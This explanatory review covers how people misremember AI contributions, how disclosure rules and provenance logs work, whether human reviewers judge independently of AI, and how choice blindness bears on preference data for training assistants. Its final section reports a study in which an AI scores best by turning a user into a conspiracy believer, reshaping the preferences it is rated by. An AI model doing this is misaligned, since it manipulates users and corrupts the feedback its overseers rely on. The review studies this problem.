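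Participants mostly said that the AI-written postcards should belong to the AI. But only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any given method when they filled in the website's free-text author field. Most gave just their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

Forgetting is a poor explanation because participants had only just used the software. Asked whether people should have to label AI-assisted text, 17 of the 30 said no. One called the AI "just a tool", and another thought people would take offence at a message its sender hadn't bothered to write. The form may also have contributed, since the "author" of a postcard can reasonably mean the person who sends it.

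A second experiment, with 96 people, replaced the blank field with a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3" and the participant's own name. Seventy-one people, or 74 percent, named the AI. In the first experiment, 7 of the 30 people who received a postcard in the same finished form had done so. The experiments differed in other ways, so the menu may not explain the whole increase. But many of the people who didn't name the AI in the blank field were probably not determined to hide it.

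The 96 participants also received a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human for it. Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit AI less readily than human ghostwriters, but their evidence is weaker than the reported test result suggests. The test compares the number who credited only Sasha (b) with the number who credited only the AI (c), using the basic formula (b − c)² ÷ (b + c). Since b − c is 79 − 71 = 8, b + c must be at least 8, and the result cannot exceed 64 ÷ 8 = 8. The paper reports 31.92. The gap could still be statistically significant, but the two totals alone are not enough to tell.

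### Which contributions people think count

People may also leave out an AI's help because they consider it too minor to mention. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 employees of a large technology company how much authorship credit a partner deserved for different kinds of help with a work document. About half imagined an AI partner and the rest a human colleague. In the table, −3 means the employee should be the sole author, 0 means equal authorship, and +3 means the partner should be the sole author.

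| Partner's contribution | Average for AI | Average for human |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Gives recommendations when asked | −1.64 | −1.54 |
| Elaborates on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes an equal share of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns notes and ideas into cohesive writing | −0.04 | 0.17 |

He and colleagues turn these averages into levels of credit. An AI that corrects spelling gets none, one that gives recommendations on request gets an acknowledgement, and one that adds new ideas becomes a secondary author. The chatbot that suggested language teachers both gave a recommendation on request and added a new idea. Two honest people could therefore remember the same conversation correctly and still disagree about whether the chatbot should be acknowledged or listed as a secondary author.

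The employees gave the AI less credit than a human for most kinds of help, but the differences for new ideas and requested recommendations were not statistically significant. There is therefore little evidence here that people discount an idea just because it came from an AI. The employees judged imagined cases, and nearly a third of them developed, designed or studied generative AI at work. Other groups may assign credit differently.

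### The cost of being open

People who remember what the AI contributed and think it matters may still expect that revealing it will hurt them. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how other students had used AI on an assignment. Both reviewers saw the same chat logs and an analysis of them by the CoTrace tool, and they identified broadly similar patterns of use. But one reviewer lowered a student's score from 100 to 0, while the other left it at 100.

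Two reviewers are too few to show how often people lose marks for being open about using AI. Still, a student who doesn't know which reviewer will read a declaration has good reason to say as little as possible. A clear rule about acceptable use might encourage honesty more than a better record of what the student did.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Zindulka and colleagues tested people who had no obvious reason to hide the AI's part but had a week to forget it, while Draxler and colleagues tested people who had almost no time to forget. The two studies show that memory errors and omissions can each occur without the other, but not how much each contributes to wrong declarations made months after using an AI.

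To test whether wrong statements about AI use come from forgetting, researchers could have people plan a project with a chatbot while software records which ideas the chatbot introduced. A week later, participants would take a private memory test that showed the original wording of each idea. They would earn money for correct answers, and nobody would connect the answers to their names. They would also write a public statement of who contributed what, for a reviewer who decided whether they received a bonus. Half would take the test first and half would write the statement first, in case one affected the other.

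Participants would then read about a stranger's project and mark which of the AI's contributions that person should have declared. This would show what they thought needed declaring, without inviting them to excuse their own omissions.

Suppose 100 of the chatbot's ideas ended up in the plans, and the public statements left out 70. In the private test, people might call 40 of those 70 their own, which would point to forgetting. They might correctly attribute the other 30 to the chatbot but think 18 of these were of a kind nobody needed to declare. That would leave 12 ideas that people apparently remembered, considered worth declaring and still omitted.

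Even those 12 might not all be deliberate omissions. Someone who had forgotten where an idea came from could correctly guess "AI" in the private test and leave the idea out of the public statement, which would make forgetting look like concealment. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers would also need to test people on their own ideas.

Another check would be to randomly assign participants to see the chat log before writing their statement, to use a form that lists what to declare, or to submit their statement anonymously. If the log greatly reduced omissions but anonymity did not, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

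### Rules that depend on memory

Many institutions rely on people to report their own AI use. The publisher Elsevier updated its rules for journals in 2026. Zhang explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026) that authors may use AI for tasks such as generating ideas, but must declare it when they submit a manuscript. *Generative AI policies for journals* requires them to state the tool, its purpose and the extent of their oversight. They must declare substantive changes to sentence structure, but not basic spelling and grammar checks.

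The suggested statement has blanks only for the tool and the reason for using it, so an author can fill it in without knowing which ideas came from the AI. But authors must also ensure that the manuscript is their "authentic and original contribution" and reflects their own insights and ideas. An author who misremembers a chatbot's idea as their own could sincerely say that the manuscript meets this requirement.

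Elsevier's advice partly addresses this problem by telling authors to keep a separate record of how they used AI. The record may include prompts, outputs and tracked changes, and editors can ask to see it. This works if authors start the record while writing, but Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals may require declarations for manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and that courts may ask lawyers, months after they filed a document, which parts an AI generated.

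Inventorship under US patent law is harder to establish afterwards, because it depends on what was in the inventor's mind. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced its 2024 guidance, only people can be inventors. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" rather than just a general goal or research plan.

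Inventors may still get help from AI. The USPTO treats it as a tool, comparable to laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas. The agency cites an 1853 court decision on Samuel Morse, under which it makes no difference whether inventors get their information from books or from conversations with experts. But the inventor must have conceived the invention.

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot how to stop a valve from leaking, receives a complete design and spends a month testing it. A year later, the engineer remembers the month of work and swears to having invented the valve. The guidance does not settle whether adopting a complete design can count as conceiving it. If it cannot, the engineer's sworn statement is false, even though the engineer believes it.

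The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so an examiner may never learn about the chatbot's part. According to Filewrapper, the 2024 guidance had already raised the question of how examiners would know how much AI was involved if applicants didn't disclose it, and the concern that applicants might play down its role to avoid a rejection. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* advises inventors to record their prompts and any later analysis or changes. It predicts that future cases will depend partly on what inventors can prove they had in mind at the time.

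### Records and other remedies

Logs made during the work, called provenance records, can spare people from remembering who contributed what. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing tool that highlights AI-written text in orange and AI-influenced text in green. A timeline shows when the user wrote and when they prompted the AI. According to *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024), writers felt that the tool would help them be more open with others about their AI use. This is evidence that they found it useful, but not that it improved their memory. Zindulka and colleagues note that the tool was not designed with memory in mind.

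People can answer more questions about AI use with more detailed records. *CreditMap* describes a test with 250 questions about who had contributed what to a scientific project. Full records allowed correct answers to 94 percent of them, compared with 68 percent for records that listed only each party's role, and none for a simple statement of whether anyone had used AI. A separate test of whether such records make credit seem fairer used language models in place of human reviewers. The results show what a record can contain, but not whether people would consult it or remember more because of it.

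Colours might also help people to remember, not just to look things up. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that interfaces could use different colours, animations or ways of interacting for the user's work and the AI's. Landau and Marsh's word-puzzle experiments indirectly support this, because more distinctive solutions led to fewer claiming errors. But nobody appears to have tested whether colour-coding improves memory for a chatbot's ideas. The colour would also disappear once the café owner described the plan aloud or rewrote it in their own words.

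Zindulka and colleagues also suggest keeping the AI's role consistent. They advise people who rely on memory to do both the thinking and the writing themselves, or to do both with AI. They add that limiting the AI to specific tasks may help some writers, but their experiment gives reason to doubt this. People were most often wrong about where ideas came from when the chatbot only supplied ideas and they wrote the sentences themselves. They answered more accurately when the workflow was consistent, but partly because who wrote a sentence was then a reliable clue to who had the idea.

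Using a chatbot for the same part of the work every time could still help people infer a source they have forgotten. Participants in the experiment couldn't reason this way because the software kept switching the chatbot on and off. If the café owner always gets ideas from the chatbot and always does the writing, the owner can answer the business partner's question without remembering the particular suggestion. But if the owner ever has an idea alone, following this rule will lead them to credit it to the chatbot.

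Researchers have tested recalling both sides' ideas together only with human pairs, and it prevented only some memory errors. It takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even when a log exists. None of these methods would stop someone from deliberately concealing the AI's part unless another person could check the record.

### What a log misses

A log records what people and software typed, but that may not show where an idea came from. Suppose the café owner's saved chat begins, "What could I do with the back room on weekday afternoons? My neighbour gives Spanish lessons and hates teaching in her kitchen." The chatbot lists five possibilities, and the third is to rent the room to language teachers. The owner replies, "Yes, the third one," and types into the plan, "Offer the back room to language teachers, Monday to Thursday."

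Two days earlier, in a separate chat about advertising, the chatbot had asked whether any of the owner's neighbours needed somewhere to meet or work. The plan may appear to be the owner's idea or the chatbot's, depending on how much of this history the record includes.

| What the record includes | What it shows | Whose idea it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in the plan | The owner typed the whole sentence | The owner's |
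| The chatbot's replies about the back room | The chatbot first proposed renting to language teachers | The chatbot's |
| The whole chat about the back room | The owner had already mentioned a neighbour with nowhere good to teach | Largely the owner's |
| Both chats | The chatbot's earlier question may have reminded the owner of the neighbour | Partly each |

Every version of the record is accurate, but even the longest can't show whether the chatbot's question reminded the owner of the neighbour or the owner had already been thinking about her for months. It also can't show whether a friend suggested the lessons over the phone.

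Kim and colleagues use their CoTrace tool to look for indirect influence within a conversation, such as when an AI's draft prompts the user to ask for something new. A log that credits each idea to whoever first typed it would not record this influence. In their travel-planning sessions, influence was indirect in 25.3 percent of influential messages when the partner was an AI, and in 14.8 percent when it was a human.

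The researchers checked a sample of the tool's results by hand and found them more than 90 percent accurate. But the people checking old conversations could see only the messages, not what the user had been thinking, so the tool can identify a likely influence but cannot confirm it.

Knowing who contributed an idea also does not settle how much credit they deserve. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a trace cannot determine whether a contribution was legitimate, whether it should reduce someone's professional credit, or who is responsible if it causes harm. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a paper on image editing with AI, reviews research that found people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone. The café owner, for example, wrote far less than the chatbot but supplied the one fact that made the plan practical.

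### The privacy cost of keeping logs

The more a log reveals about where an idea came from, the more it is likely to reveal about unrelated matters. The café owner's chats include personal details about a neighbour who may not know she appears in them. Other chats may contain the café's accounts or a complaint about the business partner. Kim and colleagues say that tools like theirs are most appropriate when users have agreed to let their logs be used. That agreement means less if a student or employee would look guilty for refusing.

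Elsevier's rules also create a tension between keeping records and protecting privacy. Authors should keep evidence of how they used AI, but must check that the tool protects their unpublished work and personal data. A service that stores nothing offers more privacy, but authors then have to save the evidence themselves.

Sharing only the relevant parts of a log would protect some private information, but it would also let people choose which evidence to leave out. If the owner showed the business partner the chat about the back room but not the one about advertising, the partner wouldn't see the chatbot's earlier question, and the plan would look more like the owner's own.

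A short note might be a reasonable compromise for everyday work. At the end of each session, with the chat still open, the user could write down the main ideas each side contributed and anything the user already had in mind. The note would reveal much less than a full log and would not depend on memory a week later. It would still miss any influence the user hadn't noticed, and nobody appears to have tested how accurate such notes would be.

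## Whether a human reviewer's judgment is still independent of the AI

Organisations often ask a person to approve an AI's recommendation before anyone acts on it. This makes the decision safer only if the reviewer adds something the AI did not supply, such as a missing fact or a fresh look at the evidence. A reviewer who has forgotten that their reasoning came from an AI may wrongly believe they have added something.

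Suppose Omar reviews claims for an insurer. He asks an assistant about a flooded kitchen, and it says the stains suggest a slow leak, which the policy does not cover. A week later, the insurer's AI system, which runs on the same model as the assistant, recommends rejecting the claim. Omar has forgotten that the assistant mentioned the stains and remembers the idea as his own. He concludes that he and the system reached the same view separately, and approves the rejection.

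### Counting one opinion twice

Suppose Omar and the AI are each right about 80 percent of claims, and that "pay" and "reject" are equally likely to be correct beforehand. If their judgments are independent, Omar is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. Then:

Both right = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Both wrong = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Chance that agreement is right = 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94 percent

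If Omar's view always comes from the AI, they always agree, and their agreement is right only as often as the AI is, which is 80 percent of the time. If his view comes from the AI in half of cases:

Agree and right = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72

Agree and wrong = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

Chance that agreement is right = 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.12) = 86 percent

An opinion from a source that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four. If Omar starts at even odds, the assistant's argument should move him to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If he mistakes that argument for his own and counts the system's recommendation as a second opinion, he multiplies by four again and reaches 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because the argument and the recommendation are the same opinion.

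| How often Omar's view comes from the AI | Agreements per 100 claims | AI mistakes he approves per 100 claims | Chance that agreement is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 68 | 4 | 94% |
| Half the time | 84 | 12 | 86% |
| Always | 100 | 20 | 80% |

Omar is right about 80 percent of claims in every row, so the insurer could not detect the problem by checking only his accuracy. A manager who reads that Omar and the system agreed could also count one opinion twice, even if Omar remembers the earlier conversation perfectly. A provenance record that included the conversation would help both the manager and Omar.

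A reviewer may often agree with an AI because the reviewer is copying it or because both are accurate. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was reliable or started checking it less carefully.

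### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

People can count the same evidence twice without forgetting where it came from. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image. They also gave the predictions too little weight. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

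Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. They define the value an AI adds as the value of the human's and the AI's information together, minus the value of the human's alone. For oversight, the subtraction goes the other way:

Value the reviewer adds = value of both together − value of the AI's information alone

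A reviewer's judgment is not at all independent of the AI if everything the reviewer knows about a case came from the AI. In the model, someone who treats their evidence as separate from the AI's when the two overlap can make worse decisions with a weak AI's help than without it.

Hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer does not guarantee independence either. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. In one condition, they answered alone first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their unaided answers were wrong on about 11 percent of the pairs the AI got right, but on 26 percent of the pairs it got wrong, presumably because some faces are hard for both. They made the same mistake as the AI on 1.9 percent of pairs, about twice the 0.9 percent expected if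 their errors were independent. The 94 percent in Omar's example may therefore be too optimistic even for a reviewer who has had no contact with the AI.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other eight gave provisional diagnoses before seeing them and could then revise.

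Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start gave final diagnoses that matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings, compared with 89 percent for those who made their own judgment first. Most findings were absent, which made agreement easy. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the AI-first group agreed 71 percent of the time and the judge-first group 65 percent. After seeing the AI's answers, the judge-first group changed only 5 percent of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with it.

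Two later experiments used generative AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 doctors diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with deliberately wrong recommendations. To be correct, a trainee had to choose both the teaching plan and the rationale that an expert panel had selected.

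| Study | Accuracy when people judged first | Accuracy when they saw the AI first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, all findings | 90% | 91% | About 190 seconds per image in both groups |
| Fogliato and colleagues, clearer findings where the AI was wrong | 66% | 62% | Not given separately |
| Everett and colleagues | 82% | 85% | 688 seconds per case judging first, 631 seeing the AI first |
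| Yan, AI right | 65.2% | 66.2% | AI-first group somewhat slower over the whole task |
| Yan, AI wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% | AI-first group somewhat slower over the whole task |

Only the last row of the table shows a clear difference. Trainees who judged first also copied the wrong recommendation in full less often, in 25.8 percent of cases against 46.8 percent. The gap among the veterinary radiologists when the AI was wrong is in the same direction but within the margin of error. The doctors' overall scores did not differ significantly, although those who saw the AI first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

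How much judging first helps probably depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Yan's experiment, judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 1.0 point when the AI was right. On those figures, the two orders would be equally accurate if the AI were wrong about 6 percent of the time, since 16.2 × 0.06 roughly equals 1.0 × 0.94. The true threshold could be quite different, because the one-point loss is not statistically different from zero and people might trust a more reliable AI more. Still, the calculation suggests that with a good AI, judging first might make little difference to average accuracy while still helping when the AI is wrong.

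The extra time in Everett and colleagues' study was modest. The difference of 57 seconds was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when they excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure. Reviewers may still dislike the extra step. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who scored sleep recordings counted brief awakenings more accurately when they used AI as a later quality check, but many preferred to have it from the start.

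Judging before seeing the AI's answer does less to protect reviewers' independence if they look again only when they disagree with the AI. Kokje and colleagues' participants reached 93.2 percent accuracy with this method, not significantly different from people who saw the AI's answer immediately. When the AI was wrong, the participants who judged first did worse, because nothing prompted them to reconsider mistakes they shared with the AI.

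The AI's opinion can also lose its independence. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. Its list still contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it had been given that answer, compared with 3 percent when it had not. To get two separate opinions, an organisation would need to keep the reviewer's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

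### Reliance and source memory

These experiments measure reliance, or how far people follow an AI's advice, not whether they later remember where their reasoning came from. A reviewer can follow advice knowing that it came from an AI, or reject a recommendation using an argument they have forgotten an AI gave them.

Reliance is also hard to measure when people agree with the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first answer matches the AI's, the final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. A forgotten source would matter most in these cases. Omar's first recorded answer would match the system's recommendation, and a judge-first procedure would count his answer as independent because the procedure started after his conversation with the assistant.

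A reviewer's accuracy may not reveal the AI's influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found in an experiment with 290 people that AI recommendations led people to require less evidence before deciding. Their overall accuracy stayed the same, but they made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

No study appears to have measured both reliance and source memory. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* comes fairly close. A quarter of the plans people wrote after seeing AI advice were more than 80 percent similar to it, compared with 1 percent of plans written without advice. But the researchers did not test whether people remembered which parts came from the AI. Zindulka and colleagues did test this, but their tasks had no correct answers, so they could not judge whether relying on the chatbot was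 wise. It is therefore unknown how often reviewers count the same evidence twice because they have forgotten its source.

Knowing the source could matter if reviewers treat AI and human opinions differently. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a human. The researchers hid the first reader's identity in about half of the cases, so the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to spot. If wariness of AI explains part of the difference, a reviewer who mistakes an AI's argument for their own would lose that protection.

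### When a less independent reviewer decides better

A reviewer's independence helps little if the reviewer is much less accurate than the AI. Suppose the AI is right about 95 percent of claims and Omar, judging independently, is right about 60 percent. In 100 claims, he would disagree with three of the AI's five mistakes, but also with 38 of its 95 correct answers. If his decision were final, accuracy would fall from about 95 to 60 percent. If he agreed with the AI on a claim, the chance that the AI was right would rise only from 95 to about 97 percent.

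*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items. Combining their separate judgments according to confidence was 69.3 percent accurate, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, but mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions.

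*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports larger benefits from assistance in a legal task. People working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement they had to check. With the AI's help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from adopting its correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones.

Omar may therefore make a better decision because he accepted the assistant's argument about the stains, but his agreement with the insurer's system is not a second opinion. If he goes back to the photographs and finds that the stains fit a burst pipe instead, he has added information, even though the assistant told him where to look. Forgetting who raised the point does much less harm when the reviewer has properly checked it.

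*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that fact-checking became more accurate when people decided only the sentences where the AI was least confident. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6 percent. But on the 280 where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

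Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when raters could see search results and quotations that the AI had found. When they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Evidence without a verdict leaves more for the reviewer to judge, although the AI still chooses what they see. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, so an organisation would need to keep testing whether the help was still useful.

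### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

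The article does not require reviewers to form a judgment before they see the AI's output, but it allows for oversight measures that the organisation using the system carries out, and these could include such a requirement.

Awareness of automation bias may not help Omar, because he would be wary of the system's recommendation but not of an argument he thinks is his own. Awareness may not be enough even when people recognise the source, since warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce the shift in people's opinions. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty about awareness.

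The rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The rule does not require either person to examine the images before learning that the system found a match. If both simply accepted the system's result, their approvals would add no evidence that the match was correct.

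## How to learn what users want after an AI has made suggestions

Developers use human judgments to train and check AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Some assistants also store what individual users say they want and adapt to it.

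Both practices treat a stated preference as information about the person who states it. But if the assistant suggested the preference and the user now reports it as their own, the report partly reflects the assistant's suggestion.

Suppose Ruth plans her retirement with an AI assistant, which suggests selling her house and buying a flat on the coast. A month later, the assistant's developer asks what she wants, and she writes "to live by the sea". She may have wanted this for years but thought she couldn't afford it, in which case the suggestion revealed an existing wish. She may never have considered where to live, in which case the suggestion helped form a new wish. Or she may have wanted to stay near her grandchildren until the suggestion changed her mind.

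A developer who stores only Ruth's final answer can't tell which of these happened, and Ruth may not know either. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a biased writing assistant also changed what people remembered thinking before they used it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People can be wrong about their own recent choices even when nobody has tried to persuade them. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it.

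People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including those they mentioned afterwards, they noticed no more than 26 percent. Some people justified a swapped choice with features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so some trace of the first choice remained. On average, people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Researchers call this effect choice blindness.

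*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether false feedback also changes what people think later. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked how much they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenter went over four answers with them, including the two that had been moved. Half the participants only read out their position, while the others also explained it. Everyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

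Participants accepted about half of the false answers. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how often their new rating was on the opposite side of the scale from their original.

| Original answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software left it alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
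| Software moved it and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Software moved it and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |

The last row probably overstates the effect of the false feedback. People were more likely to correct answers they felt sure about, so the answers they accepted were weaker opinions from the start. Comparing all the moved answers with all the unmoved ones is fairer, because the software chose at random which answers to move. By that comparison, false feedback shifted opinions by about 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

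The same problem affects the finding that explaining a false answer strengthens its influence. Explaining added about ten points to the immediate shift among accepted answers but only about three across all moved answers, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant in either experiment.

### Replications and criticisms

Earlier results on politics are mixed. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' survey answers during an election campaign. The voters detected no more than 22 percent of the changes, and the researchers reported shifts in voting intentions. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no such shifts in Argentina. Participants were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they had not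 detected the change. With faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a change in preferences shortly after the swap, but according to Strandberg and colleagues it had disappeared a week later.

A more basic objection is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the procedure on a computer with 64 people. Those who chose between colour photographs objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, these participants identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not objected to. Many had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the mismatch was part of the experiment.

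The result was weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to those in the original experiment. People picked out only 29 percent of the swaps they had let pass. But they also picked out only about half of those they had objected to aloud, so the 29 percent probably understates how many they noticed. Their pupils widened even for swaps they never reported, which suggests they were surprised.

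Grassi and colleagues give good reason to think people may know more about their choices than the early experiments implied. But why a user let a wrong answer stand makes little difference to a developer, because the system stores the same answer whether the user missed the error, was too polite to mention it or had no strong view. Silence alone also doesn't easily explain why opinions were still different a week later, although some people may have changed their minds knowingly.

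### Choice blindness in feedback on AI

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the choices, Wu presented the rejected response as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91 percent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One person called a response they had just rejected "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

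The 91 percent figure probably overestimates how many swaps people missed. A swap counted as detected only if the person explicitly wrote that they had not selected the response, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The result also gives limited support to Wu's argument that training labels are unreliable, because a platform normally records a choice as soon as the person makes it, and a later swap would not alter that label. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that a fluent written justification is poor evidence that an annotator holds a stable preference.

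### How this differs from forgetting a source

In choice blindness, people are wrong about what they chose, not about who had an idea. Ruth could remember that the assistant suggested the coast and still have changed her mind because of the suggestion. She could also wrongly believe that she suggested the coast herself, and yet have wanted to live there all along.

Misremembering where an idea came from might change what people think they want. *Depolarizing American voters*, which gave US voters false feedback on their survey answers, proposes that people infer what they think by interpreting their own responses. If so, once Ruth mistakes the assistant's suggestion for something she said herself, she may conclude that she must want it. No study appears to have tested whether mistaking an AI's suggestions for one's own changes preferences in this way.

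An assistant could also accidentally store an inaccurate summary of a conversation and later tell Ruth that she wanted to move to the coast. She would then be in much the same position as the people in the experiments who read false survey answers.

### When an AI changes the preferences it is judged by

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual model of a trained AI system has a single reward function, which scores each action by how much the person would like it. The paper adds a variable, θ, for anything about the person that affects their evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. The person can therefore score the same action differently before and after the AI has influenced them.

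In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob dislikes this content and rates being shown it at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates being shown more at +100. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories at each of H steps, and each step counts as Bob rates it at the time:

Total score = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead therefore scores best by converting Bob, although he never wanted this. If only Bob's original ratings count, the AI leaves him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the AI first learns his preferences, it keeps him a believer under that same standard.

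Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging an AI whose users can change. Six of them are easy to apply to Ruth if we suppose she first wanted to stay near her grandchildren.

| Whose judgment counts | What it would mean for Ruth | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | The assistant helps her stay near her grandchildren | It may hold her to a wish she has good reason to drop |
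| The person at each moment | The assistant tries to keep her satisfied throughout | It gains by making her wishes easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | The developer asks her after the move | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves her pleased |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The developer estimates what she would have come to want | The AI can't help her reach a better view than she would have reached alone |
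| One privileged version, such as the person after careful reflection | The assistant aims for what she would want on reflection | Someone has to decide which version is the right one |
| Every version the person could become | The assistant acts only if all of them prefer this to no help | It may have to do nothing |

One of the other two standards forbids the AI to alter how a person's preferences would otherwise develop, which can also leave it unable to act. The other has the AI consider only the next step, but a single step can be enough to influence someone.

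Relying on early preferences can also leave people unhappy. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek strongly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Reflective preferences have a similar weakness, because an AI that pursues what a person would want on reflection can still turn the actual person against it.

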